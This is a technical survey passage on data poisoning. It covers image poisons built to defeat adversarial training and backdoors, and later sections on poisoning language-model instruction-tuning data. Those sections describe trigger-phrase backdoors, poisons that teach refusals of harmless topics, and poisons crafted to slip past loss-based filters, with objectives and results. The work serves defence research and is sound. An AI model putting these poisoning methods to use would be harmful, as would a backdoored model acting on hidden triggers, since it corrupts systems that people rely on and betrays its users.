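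An attacker can more easily poison all of one class than all of the training data. In face recognition, each person is a class, and a company that hosts someone's photographs may control most of them. Fowl and colleagues perturbed only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and a recognition model's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. Error-minimizing noise lowered it to 16%.

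### Guessing the attacker's budget

The defender rarely knows $\varepsilon_{poi}$. If $\varepsilon_{adv}$ is too small, the bound doesn't hold. If it is too large, the bound holds but may be loose, because a model can have a low loss on clean images and a high worst-case loss on images near them. Training then reduces accuracy on clean images to protect against perturbations the attacker never used.

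In practice, a defensive budget smaller than the theorem requires has often been enough. In another set of tests, Tao and colleagues limited the overall size of each perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. With an attacker's budget of 0.5, the best defensive budget was about 0.4 for optimized patterns shared by a class and about 0.25 for noise tailored to each image. A defensive budget of about 0.1 largely neutralized the random patterns.

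Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 still reached about 79% accuracy against error-minimizing noise of 24/255. In the linear example, two-thirds of a cue that size would survive, so the example probably overstates how well a real network can exploit the remaining cue. However, Huang and colleagues hadn't designed their noise to withstand adversarial training, which other attackers began doing in 2022.

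The defender also has to guess what kind of change the attacker made. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset in which each image is a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit always matches the class, and ordinary networks learn to rely on it alone. When the researchers randomized the digits at test time, a VGG-16 network classified only 49.1% of the images correctly.

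Shah and colleagues tried adversarial training on this dataset in 2020, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. Accuracy with random digits was only 51.6%, because the differences between digits are much larger than that. Tao and colleagues instead let the defender change the digit without limit but not the photograph, which raised accuracy to 91.2%. However, they knew exactly where the misleading cue was, and a defender facing an unknown attacker usually doesn't.

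### Mixed results against backdoors

The theorem limits the loss on clean images. A backdoored model can fit every clean image and still respond to its trigger, so a low adversarial loss doesn't rule out a backdoor. Many triggers also far exceed the defender's budget. A small patch can turn a black pixel white, and in the linear example a cue that large loses only 3% of its effect when the defender's budget is 8/255.

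Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the effect of adversarial training on a backdoor depends on the trigger. They put a small checkerboard on 0.5% of CIFAR-10's training images, all from the target class. As the adversarial-training budget rose to 12/255, the backdoor became more effective, reaching 100% success while accuracy fell to about 80%. It stopped working only at 16/255, when accuracy was about 70%. One possible reason is that smaller budgets suppress weak natural features but hardly affect the patch, making the patch relatively more useful to the network.

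Spatial adversarial training, another form of adversarial training, moves pixels to new positions instead of changing their values. This distorts a small patch, and it cut the checkerboard's success rate to 3.03%, with an accuracy of 84.21%. Random movements that reduced accuracy by about the same amount left the success rate at 44.98%.

The ranking of the two methods reversed when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image. Ordinary adversarial training with a small budget of 4/255 cut the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, while spatial training lowered it only to about 80%.

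Since a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two methods. In their 2022 tests of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered average attack success from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, average attack success fell from 97.85% to 5.46% and accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18%. *GARD* (2026), a defense for models trained on paired images and text, also combines a small change to the whole image with an optimized patch, because the whole-image change may miss a trigger confined to one spot.

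Gao and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, a version of Sleeper Agent with an adversarially trained surrogate. Even with a poison budget of 16/255, it succeeded less than 3% of the time against ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. This is weak evidence of robustness, because even without any defense their version succeeded only 48.68% of the time at that poison budget, whereas Souri and colleagues had reported 85% with the same budget and poison fraction. Gao and colleagues suspect that their optimization problem was too hard to solve well, so a better search might still find poisons that work.

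## Which availability poisons defeat adversarial training?

Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 that adversarial training limits a model's loss on clean images, but their theorem helps the defender only if the adversarial-training budget is at least as large as the poison budget and training reaches a low adversarial loss on the poisoned data. The first attacks aimed at adversarial training avoided the theorem by using a poison budget at least twice the defender's. Later attacks stayed within the defender's budget. One made the adversarial loss hard to lower, and another targeted robustness, which the theorem doesn't cover, rather than clean accuracy.

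Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on test images that an attacker has also perturbed, usually by up to 8/255. Adversarial training is meant to raise robust accuracy, so a defender may care about it as much as about clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified test images.

### Cues too large for the defender to cancel

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, started from class-targeted noise like that of Fowl and colleagues, which adversarial training had defeated. They attributed the failure to crafting the noise on an ordinarily trained network. Such a network relies partly on features that small perturbations can erase, and an adversarially trained victim learns to ignore those features. Wang and colleagues instead crafted the noise on an adversarially trained network, so that it contained features the victim would use. With a poison budget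 of 32/255 and an adversarial-training budget of 8/255, this noise cut the victim's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 50% to about 30%. Noise crafted on an ordinary network had almost no effect with the same budgets.

The attacker also has to move every image of a class toward the same wrong class. Doing this, for example with the next class in the list, lowered robust accuracy to between 30% and 35%. Moving each image toward a random class, its least likely class or the class it most resembles did little harm. If the planted features differ between images of the same class, the victim's model can't learn a wrong rule from them.

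Their full attack is called ADVIN, for "adversarially inducing noise". It doesn't use a finished surrogate, because a network trained on clean data behaves differently from a victim that starts from random parameters and sees only poisons. The attacker also starts from random parameters, assigns each class $y$ a wrong class $g(y)$, and alternates between two steps:

1. Perturb each image so that the surrogate gives it the wrong class:

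$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{poi}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, g(y_i))$$

2. Adversarially train the surrogate to give the perturbed images those wrong classes:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta'} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i+\delta', g(y_i))$$

The attacker stops once the surrogate assigns 99% of the poisons to their wrong classes, usually within one pass through the data, and releases the images with their original labels. In the 2021 tests, these poisons lowered the victim's robust accuracy from 51.71% to 0.57%, while poisons crafted on a fully trained robust network lowered it only to 31.4%. The victim's accuracy on perturbed training images was above 95%, so the defender would have seen no sign of the attack during training.

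Those results depend on the attacker's much larger budget. The next table keeps $\varepsilon_{poi}$ at 32/255 and varies $\varepsilon_{adv}$.

| $\varepsilon_{adv}$ | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, ADVIN | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, ADVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62% | 18.05% | 29.26% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% | 41.05% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% | 51.71% | 0.57% |
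| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% | 52.54% | 44.25% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% | 29.38% | 27.83% |

When the defender trains with a radius of 16/255, half the attacker's budget, the poisons hardly affect clean accuracy. But adversarial training at that radius itself lowers clean accuracy by about 17 points, so a large poison budget does harm even when the training cancels the poison. A large budget also makes the poison more visible, since 32/255 is an eighth of the full color range. Wang and colleagues show that people can still recognize the images, which is a weaker standard than not noticing the noise.

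Wen (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested ADVIN with both budgets at 8/255. The victim reached 86.76% clean accuracy, slightly more than the 84.88% it reached when trained on clean data.

### Noise that anticipates the defender's search

Error-minimizing noise makes an image easy to fit, but the defender's search can raise the loss again. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues put that search inside the attacker's own problem:

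$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{poi}}\; \max_{\|\delta'_i\|_\infty \le \hat{\varepsilon}_{adv}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i+\delta'_i, y_i)$$

Here $\hat{\varepsilon}_{adv}$ is the attacker's guess at the defender's perturbation budget. Ordinary error-minimizing noise changes an image so that the loss on it is low. Robust error-minimizing noise is optimized to keep the loss low under every further perturbation the defender can try.

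Fu and colleagues point out that this requires $\varepsilon_{poi}$ to be larger than $\hat{\varepsilon}_{adv}$. Otherwise, as in the upper-bound theorem, the defender's search can return to the original image, so the noise can't hide anything.

Random crops and flips make the basic version ineffective. With a poison budget of 8/255 and an adversarial-training budget of 4/255, the victim still reached 89.41% accuracy, compared with 89.51% on clean data. Fu and colleagues fixed this by averaging over random crops and flips while computing the noise, as gradient-matching attackers do, which lowered accuracy to 48.16%. The following 2022 results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $\varepsilon_{poi}$ at 8/255 and robust noise designed for a defender who uses 4/255.

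| $\varepsilon_{adv}$ | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Robust error-minimizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

Poisons are much less effective when the attacker underestimates the defender's perturbation budget. Noise designed for a defender who uses 2/255 left the victim with 75.14% accuracy when the defender used 4/255. In Wen's tests, when the defender matched the attacker's 8/255, the victim reached 84.21% accuracy, within a point of its accuracy on clean data.

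The noise also works on other networks, except DenseNet-121. With noise of 8/255 against adversarial training at 4/255, accuracy fell from 89.79% to 40.65% on a ResNet-50 but only from 83.27% to 81.48% on a DenseNet-121. In 2021, Tao and colleagues' random patterns had no effect on DenseNet-121.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) attributes most of the noise's resistance to the surrogate's robustness and little to training the noise against adversarial perturbations. Its attack instead trains the noise against random perturbations, which take much less time to compute. ADVIN's results are consistent with this, since its noise first became effective with a robust surrogate.

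### Poisons that raise accuracy and lower robustness

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker and the defender the same budget, 8/255. It changes the attacker's goal to lowering the victim's robust accuracy, even if clean accuracy rises.

The attacker adversarially trains a network with a small budget of 2/255, freezes it, and perturbs each training image to lower the network's loss on that image. Tao and colleagues call these changes "hypocritical perturbations" because they strengthen features that predict the correct label but that an evasion attack can easily reverse.

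Their explanation uses the linear model from 2021. In that model, with both budgets at $2\eta$, exaggerating the weak features raised clean accuracy under adversarial training from 84.1% to 92.1%. The gain comes from the weak features, which average only $y\eta$ in clean data. A test-time perturbation of $2\eta$ moves each of these averages to $-y\eta$, and together the weak features cancel the strong feature. Robust accuracy falls from 83.6% to 49.4%, about the same as guessing between two classes.

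The same pattern appeared in real networks in 2022, with both budgets at 8/255. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of evasion attacks.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, clean data | Clean accuracy, poisoned data | Robust accuracy, clean data | Robust accuracy, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% | 88.07% | 46.99% | 35.44% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.95% | 96.06% | 50.50% | 35.43% |
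| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% | 62.22% | 24.30% | 18.74% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.34% | 55.92% | 18.54% | 12.53% |

This attack is worse than doing nothing for a data owner who wants to make photographs useless for training. But it does threaten a company that needs a robust model, and the poisoned model would look better than a clean one in a routine accuracy check.

A larger defensive budget solves most of the problem. If the attacker moves each training image by at most $\varepsilon$, and an evasion attack later moves a clean image by at most $\varepsilon$, the two resulting images are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so adversarial training with a budget of $2\varepsilon$ covers both changes. Tao and colleagues prove that a model with low adversarial loss at $2\varepsilon$ is robust at $\varepsilon$ against any such poison. In their linear model, a budget of $\varepsilon + \eta$ is enough against hypocritical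 perturbations.

On CIFAR-10, the best budget was 14/255, which restored robust accuracy to 48.63% with a clean accuracy of 80.00%. The resulting model was slightly more robust than the one trained on clean data at 8/255, but about two points less accurate. Data augmentation was less effective, and the best option tested, Gaussian smoothing, raised robust accuracy only to 40.07%. However, the defender has to suspect an attack first, and finding the right budget takes several slow training runs.

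### Entangled features

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, returned to the usual goal of lowering clean accuracy. They claimed that their method, EntF, achieves this when the defender's budget is at least as large as the attacker's. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes EntF as challenging the consensus that such poisons can hardly harm an adversarially trained model.

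Most availability poisons give the victim an easy cue that separates the classes. EntF, short for "entangled features", makes the classes hard to separate. The attacker trains a reference network adversarially, with a budget of 4/255, and looks at its last layer before the output. This layer turns an image $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$. For each class $y$, the attacker averages the features of its clean images to get a centroid $\mu_y$. The first version of the attack pushes every image away from its own centroid:

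$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{poi}} \|h(x+\delta) - \mu_y\|_2$$

The second version pulls it toward the centroid of the nearest other class, $y'$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{poi}} \|h(x+\delta) - \mu_{y'}\|_2$$

After either change, a dog photograph has fewer of the robust features that mark dogs, and its features may resemble those of cats or horses. As with mislabeled data, similar features appear under different labels, which makes the classes harder to separate. The defender's search makes this overlap worse.

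As a check, Wen reversed the perturbations to push images toward the centroids of their own classes. Adversarial training on these images reached 88.72% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.88% when training on clean data. Like the hypocritical perturbations, the reversed noise makes the classes easier to separate and raises clean accuracy.

#### Results at equal and larger defensive budgets

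With both budgets at 8/255, pushing lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 13.31 points, from 84.88% to 71.57%. Pulling lowered it to 72.99%. The most damaging earlier poison in the comparison, error-maximizing noise crafted on an ordinary network, lowered accuracy by only 1.77 points.

Wen and colleagues liken the 13.31-point fall in accuracy to discarding 83% of the training data. Their other measurements support this, since adversarial training on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 73.23%, and discarding slightly more than 80% would lower accuracy to about the same level as the attack does. The comparison is weaker evidence about how useful the poisoned images are for training than it seems, because adversarial training loses accuracy slowly as data is removed. Discarding 40% of the images lowered accuracy by only about three points.

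Clean accuracy fell from 59.50% to 47.29% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.95% to 41.32% on Tiny ImageNet. Poisons crafted on a ResNet-18 also worked on four other architectures, including DenseNet-121, whose accuracy fell from 87.22% to 74.35%.

A larger defensive budget doesn't restore the lost accuracy:

| $\varepsilon_{poi}$ | $\varepsilon_{adv}$ = 4/255 | $\varepsilon_{adv}$ = 8/255 | $\varepsilon_{adv}$ = 16/255 |
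|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 90.31% | 84.88% | 73.78% |
| 4/255 | 84.37% | 79.25% | 69.35% |
| 8/255 | 75.39% | 71.57% | 63.73% |
| 16/255 | 50.27% | 60.29% | 53.03% |

The poisons still lower accuracy by 10.05 points when the defender's budget is 16/255, twice the attacker's 8/255. The defender does best here with a budget of 4/255, half the attacker's, because a larger budget reduces accuracy by more than it recovers.

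A simpler objective achieves much of the same effect as EntF's feature objective. Wen also perturbed the images only to raise their loss on the same robust reference network, which is Fowl and colleagues' error-maximizing attack with a different surrogate. This lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 72.86%, close to the 71.57% for EntF. The feature objective had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100, where it lowered accuracy to 47.29% compared with 50.45% for the simpler attack, and on Tiny ImageNet (41.32% compared with 45.47%).

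In 2022, Tao and colleagues had also found that poisons can lower clean accuracy when the poisoning and adversarial training budgets are equal, though by less. As a comparison for their own attack, they crafted loss-raising perturbations on a network trained with a budget of 2/255. With both main budgets at 8/255, these perturbations lowered clean accuracy from 93.95% to 87.50% on SVHN and from 56.15% to 52.14% on CIFAR-100, but not on Tiny ImageNet.

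#### Why the upper bound still holds

The theorem doesn't guarantee a low adversarial loss on the poisoned images. In Wen's loss curves, that loss stayed higher on the entangled data than on clean data, so the bound still held but gave a weaker guarantee.

The theorem's guarantee is loose even without poison. The theorem also holds if "loss" means the share of mistakes, and it then guarantees that a model's clean accuracy is at least its robust accuracy on the poisoned data. In Tao and colleagues' 2022 tests, a model trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of about 50% and a clean accuracy of about 82%, so the theorem would have guaranteed a clean accuracy of only about 50%. An attack that lowers clean accuracy to 72% still leaves it well above that minimum.

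A linear model shows how an attacker can make adversarial training discard useful features. Suppose the label $y$ is $\pm 1$, one strong feature averages $y$, 100 medium features each average $0.15y$, and all have noise of variance one. The attacker and the defender can each change every feature by up to 0.1. On clean data, adversarial training in effect shrinks each average by 0.1, which leaves $0.05y$ for each medium feature. If the attacker first shifts every feature by 0.1 toward the wrong class, the medium features average only $0.05y$ before the defender perturbs them. The defender's perturbation more than cancels that, so the best classifier uses only the strong feature.

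| Training data | Clean accuracy guaranteed by the bound | Actual clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| Poisoned | 78.8% | 84.1% |

The actual accuracy is above the guarantee in both rows, but the attack lowers it by ten points. The attacker has destroyed features that were strong enough to withstand one subtraction of 0.1 but not two.

The example has only two classes, so it can't show why class-targeted noise like ADVIN fails at equal budgets. Wen's explanation is that earlier poisons leave the classes well separated in feature space. The victim can then reach a low adversarial loss, which, by the theorem, limits its loss on clean data.

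#### What informed defenders tried

Wen combined adversarial training with six common image operations, including JPEG compression, blending pairs of images and converting to grayscale. None raised accuracy by more than about 0.3 points, and four lowered it by more than one point. Stopping training early doesn't help either, because accuracy on clean images rises steadily during training and levels off too low.

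The next defenses assumed more knowledge of the attack, but no clean copy of the data. With both budgets at 8/255, all of them left the victim well short of the 84.88% it reached on clean data:

| Defense added to adversarial training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.57% |
| Remove images whose features lie close to those of another class | 72.43% |
| Move images back toward their class centroids, using a CIFAR-100 network | 72.97% |
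| Search for perturbations that push features from their centroid, instead of raising the loss | 72.99% |
| Move images back toward their class centroids, knowing the exact push objective | 75.32% |

The last defense is designed with knowledge of the attacker's objective but still recovers less than a third of the loss. One likely reason is that the defender computes features and centroids with a network trained on poisoned images, so the defender doesn't know where the images originally were in feature space. A defender with a clean robust network could do better but, as Wen notes, could also just use that network and ignore the poisoned data.

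These tests are more demanding than most in this field because the defender adapts to a fixed attack. The attack's designers ran the tests themselves, and they suggest trying techniques for learning from noisy labels next but didn't test any. Wen used the CIFAR-100 network only to undo the perturbations and didn't start the victim's training from it, though that would have been a simpler way to benefit from clean features.

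### The right baseline, and the defender's choice of budget

Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data, so the measured drop from a poison depends on the baseline. In Wen's tests, ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 reached 94.59% accuracy. Adversarial training on data poisoned with EntF scored about 23 points lower when the poison and the training both used a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarial training alone accounts for 9.71 of those points, and the poison accounts for the other 13.31.

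For a data owner, the relevant figure is the best accuracy that a thief could reach with any training method. EntF's poisons are weaker against ordinary training when they come from a more robust reference network, so Wen designed a hybrid that pushes features away from their centroids on several networks at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_{poi}} \|h_0(x+\delta) - \mu_{y,0}\|_2 + \sum_i \lambda_i \|h_i(x+\delta) - \mu_{y,i}\|_2$$

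Here $h_0$ comes from an ordinary network, the other $h_i$ come from networks adversarially trained at 2/255 and 4/255, and the weights $\lambda_i$ set the balance between them. The table compares this attack with others on CIFAR-10, all with a poison budget of 8/255.

| Poison | Ordinary training | $\varepsilon_{adv}$ = 4/255 | $\varepsilon_{adv}$ = 8/255 | $\varepsilon_{adv}$ = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
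| None | 94.59% | 90.31% | 84.88% | 73.78% |
| Error-minimizing | 25.69% | 90.47% | 84.91% | 79.81% |
| Error-maximizing | 9.91% | 88.98% | 83.11% | 71.31% |
| ADVIN | 77.31% | 90.08% | 86.76% | 72.16% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 25.59% | 46.57% | 84.21% | 85.76% |
| Hypocritical (2022 version) | 75.22% | 84.82% | 86.56% | 82.26% |
| Hybrid entangled features | 12.93% | 76.55% | 74.30% | 65.75% |

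Adversarial training reaches at least 85% accuracy at some budget against every poison except the hybrid. Against the hybrid, its best accuracy is 76.55%, about 18 points below ordinary training on clean data and 13.76 points below adversarial training on clean data at the same budget.

Robust error-minimizing noise greatly reduces a defender's accuracy under adversarial training with a budget of 4/255, but increases it with a budget of 16/255. At 16/255, the defender reaches 85.76% accuracy, 12 points higher than when it trains on clean data with the same budget. This is probably because the defender's search removes only the exaggerated part of the weak features, as it does in the linear model.

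To use this, a defender must know which budget works best. Accuracy on held-out poisoned images won't show that, because a model trained in the ordinary way can be highly accurate on them and still fail on clean images. The defender therefore needs some trustworthy clean images for validation, though far fewer than for training.

### When some of the data is clean

In all the results so far, the attacker perturbs the whole training set. The next table gives results for attacks that perturb only part of CIFAR-10. The first figure in each cell is the victim's clean accuracy after adversarial training on all the images, and the second is its accuracy after training on the clean images alone. All three poisons come from the tests already described, and the budgets differ between columns.

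| Poison fraction | ADVIN, $\varepsilon_{poi}$ 32/255, $\varepsilon_{adv}$ 8/255 | Robust error-minimizing, $\varepsilon_{poi}$ 8/255, $\varepsilon_{adv}$ 4/255 | Entangled features, $\varepsilon_{poi}$ 8/255, $\varepsilon_{adv}$ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.69% / 84.05% | 89.60% / 88.17% | 81.41% / 83.66% |
| 40% | 84.25% / 82.61% | 89.34% / 86.76% | 78.67% / 81.82% |
| 60% | 82.57% / 79.03% | 89.61% / 85.07% | 75.84% / 79.16% |
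| 80% | 80.57% / 73.98% | 88.09% / 79.41% | 73.56% / 73.23% |
| 100% | 56.52% / none | 48.16% / none | 71.57% / none |

ADVIN and robust error-minimizing noise lose most of their effect once a fifth of the images are clean. With that mix, the victim model scores 6.6 and 8.7 points higher, respectively, than when it trains on the clean images alone. The clean images probably teach the model real features, which it can then also find in the poisoned images despite the poison's cue.

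Whether poisoned images improve the defender's model depends on the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. When the defender used 2/255 instead of 4/255, training on a mixture with 80% of the images poisoned by robust error-minimizing noise gave 82.98% accuracy, slightly below the 83.37% from the clean images alone. The noise kept the poisoned images from being useful to the defender, though the model was still fairly good. Accuracy after training on the full mixture measures the damage to the defender's model, while the difference from training on the clean images alone measures how well the noise protects the owner of the poisoned images.

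Unlike the other two attacks, entangled features do more harm than removing the poisoned images would. At poison fractions from 20% to 60%, training on the poisons gives accuracy two to three points lower than deleting them, so they interfere with what the network learns from clean images. Perturbing a fifth of the data lowers accuracy by 3.47 points compared with a clean dataset. That is a small effect for 10,000 altered images, but the other two attacks had almost none at that fraction. The attack also works almost as well without access to the rest of the dataset. Accuracy was 81.84% when the centroids were computed only from the images the attacker controls, compared with 81.41% when they were computed from the full dataset.

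Hypocritical perturbations also weaken gradually as the share of clean training images grows. With both budgets at 8/255, robust accuracy against a standard evasion attack was 37.61% when all the images were poisoned, 41.51% when 10% were clean, 46.98% when 40% were clean, and 50.63% when all were clean.

A defender who knows which images are clean can do better by training normally on those alone than by adversarial training on the mixture. In Fowl and colleagues' 2021 tests, ordinary training on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 87.90% accuracy, compared with the 73.56% that adversarial training reached when the other four-fifths were poisoned with entangled features. The resulting model wouldn't be robust to evasion attacks, but a defender who adopted adversarial training only because of poisons wouldn't need that robustness.

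A thief may also be able to repair a model after training. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* describes a finding that slight changes to the weights of a classifier trained on unlearnable data can restore its performance. This is a particular problem because data owners can't alter their images again after releasing them. Wen's attack also has a practical limit, since the owner needs access to the training set to perturb it. That is realistic for a company preparing a dataset for release, but less so for someone protecting a few private photographs.

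## Does loss filtering catch poisons in language-model fine-tuning data?

Developers often fine-tune language models on examples that other people wrote. In instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a response, and the model learns to answer new requests in a similar way. Some of these examples come from users and others from public collections that accept contributions, so an attacker can add a few poisoned examples.

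### What loss means for a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position, it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss of an example with request $x$ and response $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

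A response has a low loss if the model assigns high probability to most of its tokens. Fluent text contains many such tokens, whatever its content. The made-up probabilities below show how these tokens can hide a poison from a loss filter.

| Response | Tokens | Probability of each token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, helpful answer | 100 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Poisoned refusal | 10 | 0.01 for the first, 0.95 for the rest | 0.51 |
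| Poisoned one-word label | 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both poisons contain one token to which the model assigns a very low probability. In the refusal, nine predictable tokens follow it and bring the average loss below that of the clean answer. Attackers of linear models had to calculate which points would have low loss, but here they can simply use a stock phrase.

Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the response tokens. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning attacks on instruction-tuned models, attacks succeeded much less often when the loss also included the request tokens. Including them changes what the model learns from each example but doesn't identify the poisoned ones.

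### Removing the examples with the highest loss

Wan, Wallace and colleagues proposed a loss filter for fine-tuning data in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets with about 500 examples each. Their 100 poisons were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labeled "positive". On tasks it hadn't trained on, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative test texts that mentioned James Bond.

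The filter removed the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss after two passes through the data, which caught half the poisons. The model retrained on the rest had a misclassification rate of 35.2%, and its accuracy on ordinary validation data was 3.0% lower. The dataset had roughly 5,000 examples, so the filter discarded about 315, of which about 265 were clean.

These poisons had high loss partly because of how Wan and colleagues chose them. They reasoned from a simple linear model that counts phrases. Let $c$ be the number of times the trigger phrase occurs in a text, $w$ the phrase's weight and $p$ the probability that the model gives to the label "positive". Then

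$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -c\,(1-p)$$

A poison pulls the weight up harder if it repeats the phrase or if the model considers the text negative (a small $p$). The researchers looked for texts with both properties, but a small $p$ also means a high loss. An attacker who expected a loss filter could accept a weaker pull in exchange for a lower loss. In the same study, poisons with correct labels, which should be easier to fit, still caused 55.6% misclassification with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400, but the filter was tested only on mislabeled poisons.

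The result also depended heavily on when the defender measured the loss:

| Training before the defender measures the loss | Data removed to catch half the poisons |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Two passes | 6.3% |
| Six passes | 53.2% |

Random removal would need to discard 50% of the examples. Before fine-tuning, the model also has high loss on many clean examples, and after six passes it has learned the poisons. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisons has no direct way to find the best time to filter between those two points.

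Stopping training after two passes instead of ten worked better against this attack than the filter did. It lowered the misclassification rate to 21.4% and reduced validation accuracy by 4.5%. By then, the model had learned most of the clean tasks but little of the poison.

### Poisons that teach a model to refuse

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, studied poisons that make a model refuse harmless requests about a chosen topic or group of people. With 2% of the training data poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 68% of requests about the targets. In the main tests, which used 12%, it still answered nearly all other requests. The poisoned responses are polite refusals, which a reviewer might mistake for ordinary safety training data.

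One experiment tested the loss filter on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 10,000 training examples, 1% of which were poisons. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisons, about as many as random removal would. The defender would be left with 52 poisons among 5,000 examples, still about 1%.

Al Mamun and colleagues conjecture that the aligned model (one already trained to decline harmful requests) knew how to refuse, and so found refusals easier to learn than new answers. Their mathematical argument measures how far fine-tuning has to move the model's output probabilities. If the model refuses a request with probability $p$ and the attacker wants to raise this to $\alpha$, the smallest possible change, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

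$$D(\alpha \,\|\, p) = \alpha \log\frac{\alpha}{p} + (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

For $\alpha = 0.9$, the change is about 3.8 if the model already refuses 1% of the time. If the attacker wants a kind of answer that the model would give only once in a million tries, the required change is about 12.1, and more if the attacker also wants to control the wording.

To test whether refusals are easier to teach than strange answers, researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 100 requests, paired either with refusals or with answers the model would not be expected to give. The refusals required smaller gradients, which supports this idea. But a loss filter compares refusals with ordinary clean responses, which are also easy for the model, so the result does not show that refusals would get past the filter.

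When the loss was measured may explain the filter's failure just as well. It was measured after six training passes, and at that point the 2023 filter had to discard 53.2% of the data to catch half of a different set of poisons. The 48% result therefore doesn't show that refusals are harder to find than other poisons.

### Poisons with the lowest loss in the dataset

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, measured the loss after two passes, the point at which the filter had worked in 2023. They planted backdoors in data for three tasks:

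- In multiple-choice exam questions, an unusual format for the answer options made the model choose the first option.
- In tweets, any mention of AI made the model label the sentiment negative.
- In open-ended questions, harmless requests about subjects such as preventing self-harm made the model refuse.

The filter's score was the chance that a random poison has a higher loss than a random clean example. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The filter scored 0.029 on the exam questions and 0.000 on both the tweets and the refusals. Nearly every poison had a lower loss than nearly every clean example, so a defender who removed high-loss examples would have discarded almost only clean data.

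Like the 2023 poisons, these had wrong labels or unwanted responses, and the models trained for the same number of passes, so two passes is not a safe rule. How much a model learns in two passes also depends on the dataset size, the step size and the poison fraction, which was 2% to 10% here.

The refusal test also weakens the conjecture about aligned models. Wu and colleagues started from models with no instruction tuning, and the poisoned refusals still ended up with very low loss. However, they measured the loss after the models had trained on the poisons twice, so the models could have learned the refusals from the poisons.

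The researchers suggest that removing the examples with the lowest loss might work better. That probably would have worked better in their tests, but it would have kept the James Bond poisons of 2023. Image backdoors present the same difficulty. Alex and colleagues found that networks learn some backdoors faster than clean data and others more slowly. Removing the lowest-loss responses from instruction data might also delete the legitimate refusals that teach a model to decline dangerous requests.

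### Filters that don't use the loss

Some newer filters for text look for signs of poison other than loss. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups responses by their distinctive words. Backdoor poisons tend to cluster because the attacker wants one particular output, while clean responses are more varied. *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each example's gradient is spread over different directions. The spread tends to be more even for poisons, perhaps because they have to connect a trigger to a response while keeping the model working normally.

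Such signs are weaker if the poisons look like ordinary examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 clean mathematics examples and tried to find them with several anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most configurations found no poisons. The best missed more than half, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed poisons and false alarms, was 0.378 out of 1.

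### Phantom Transfer

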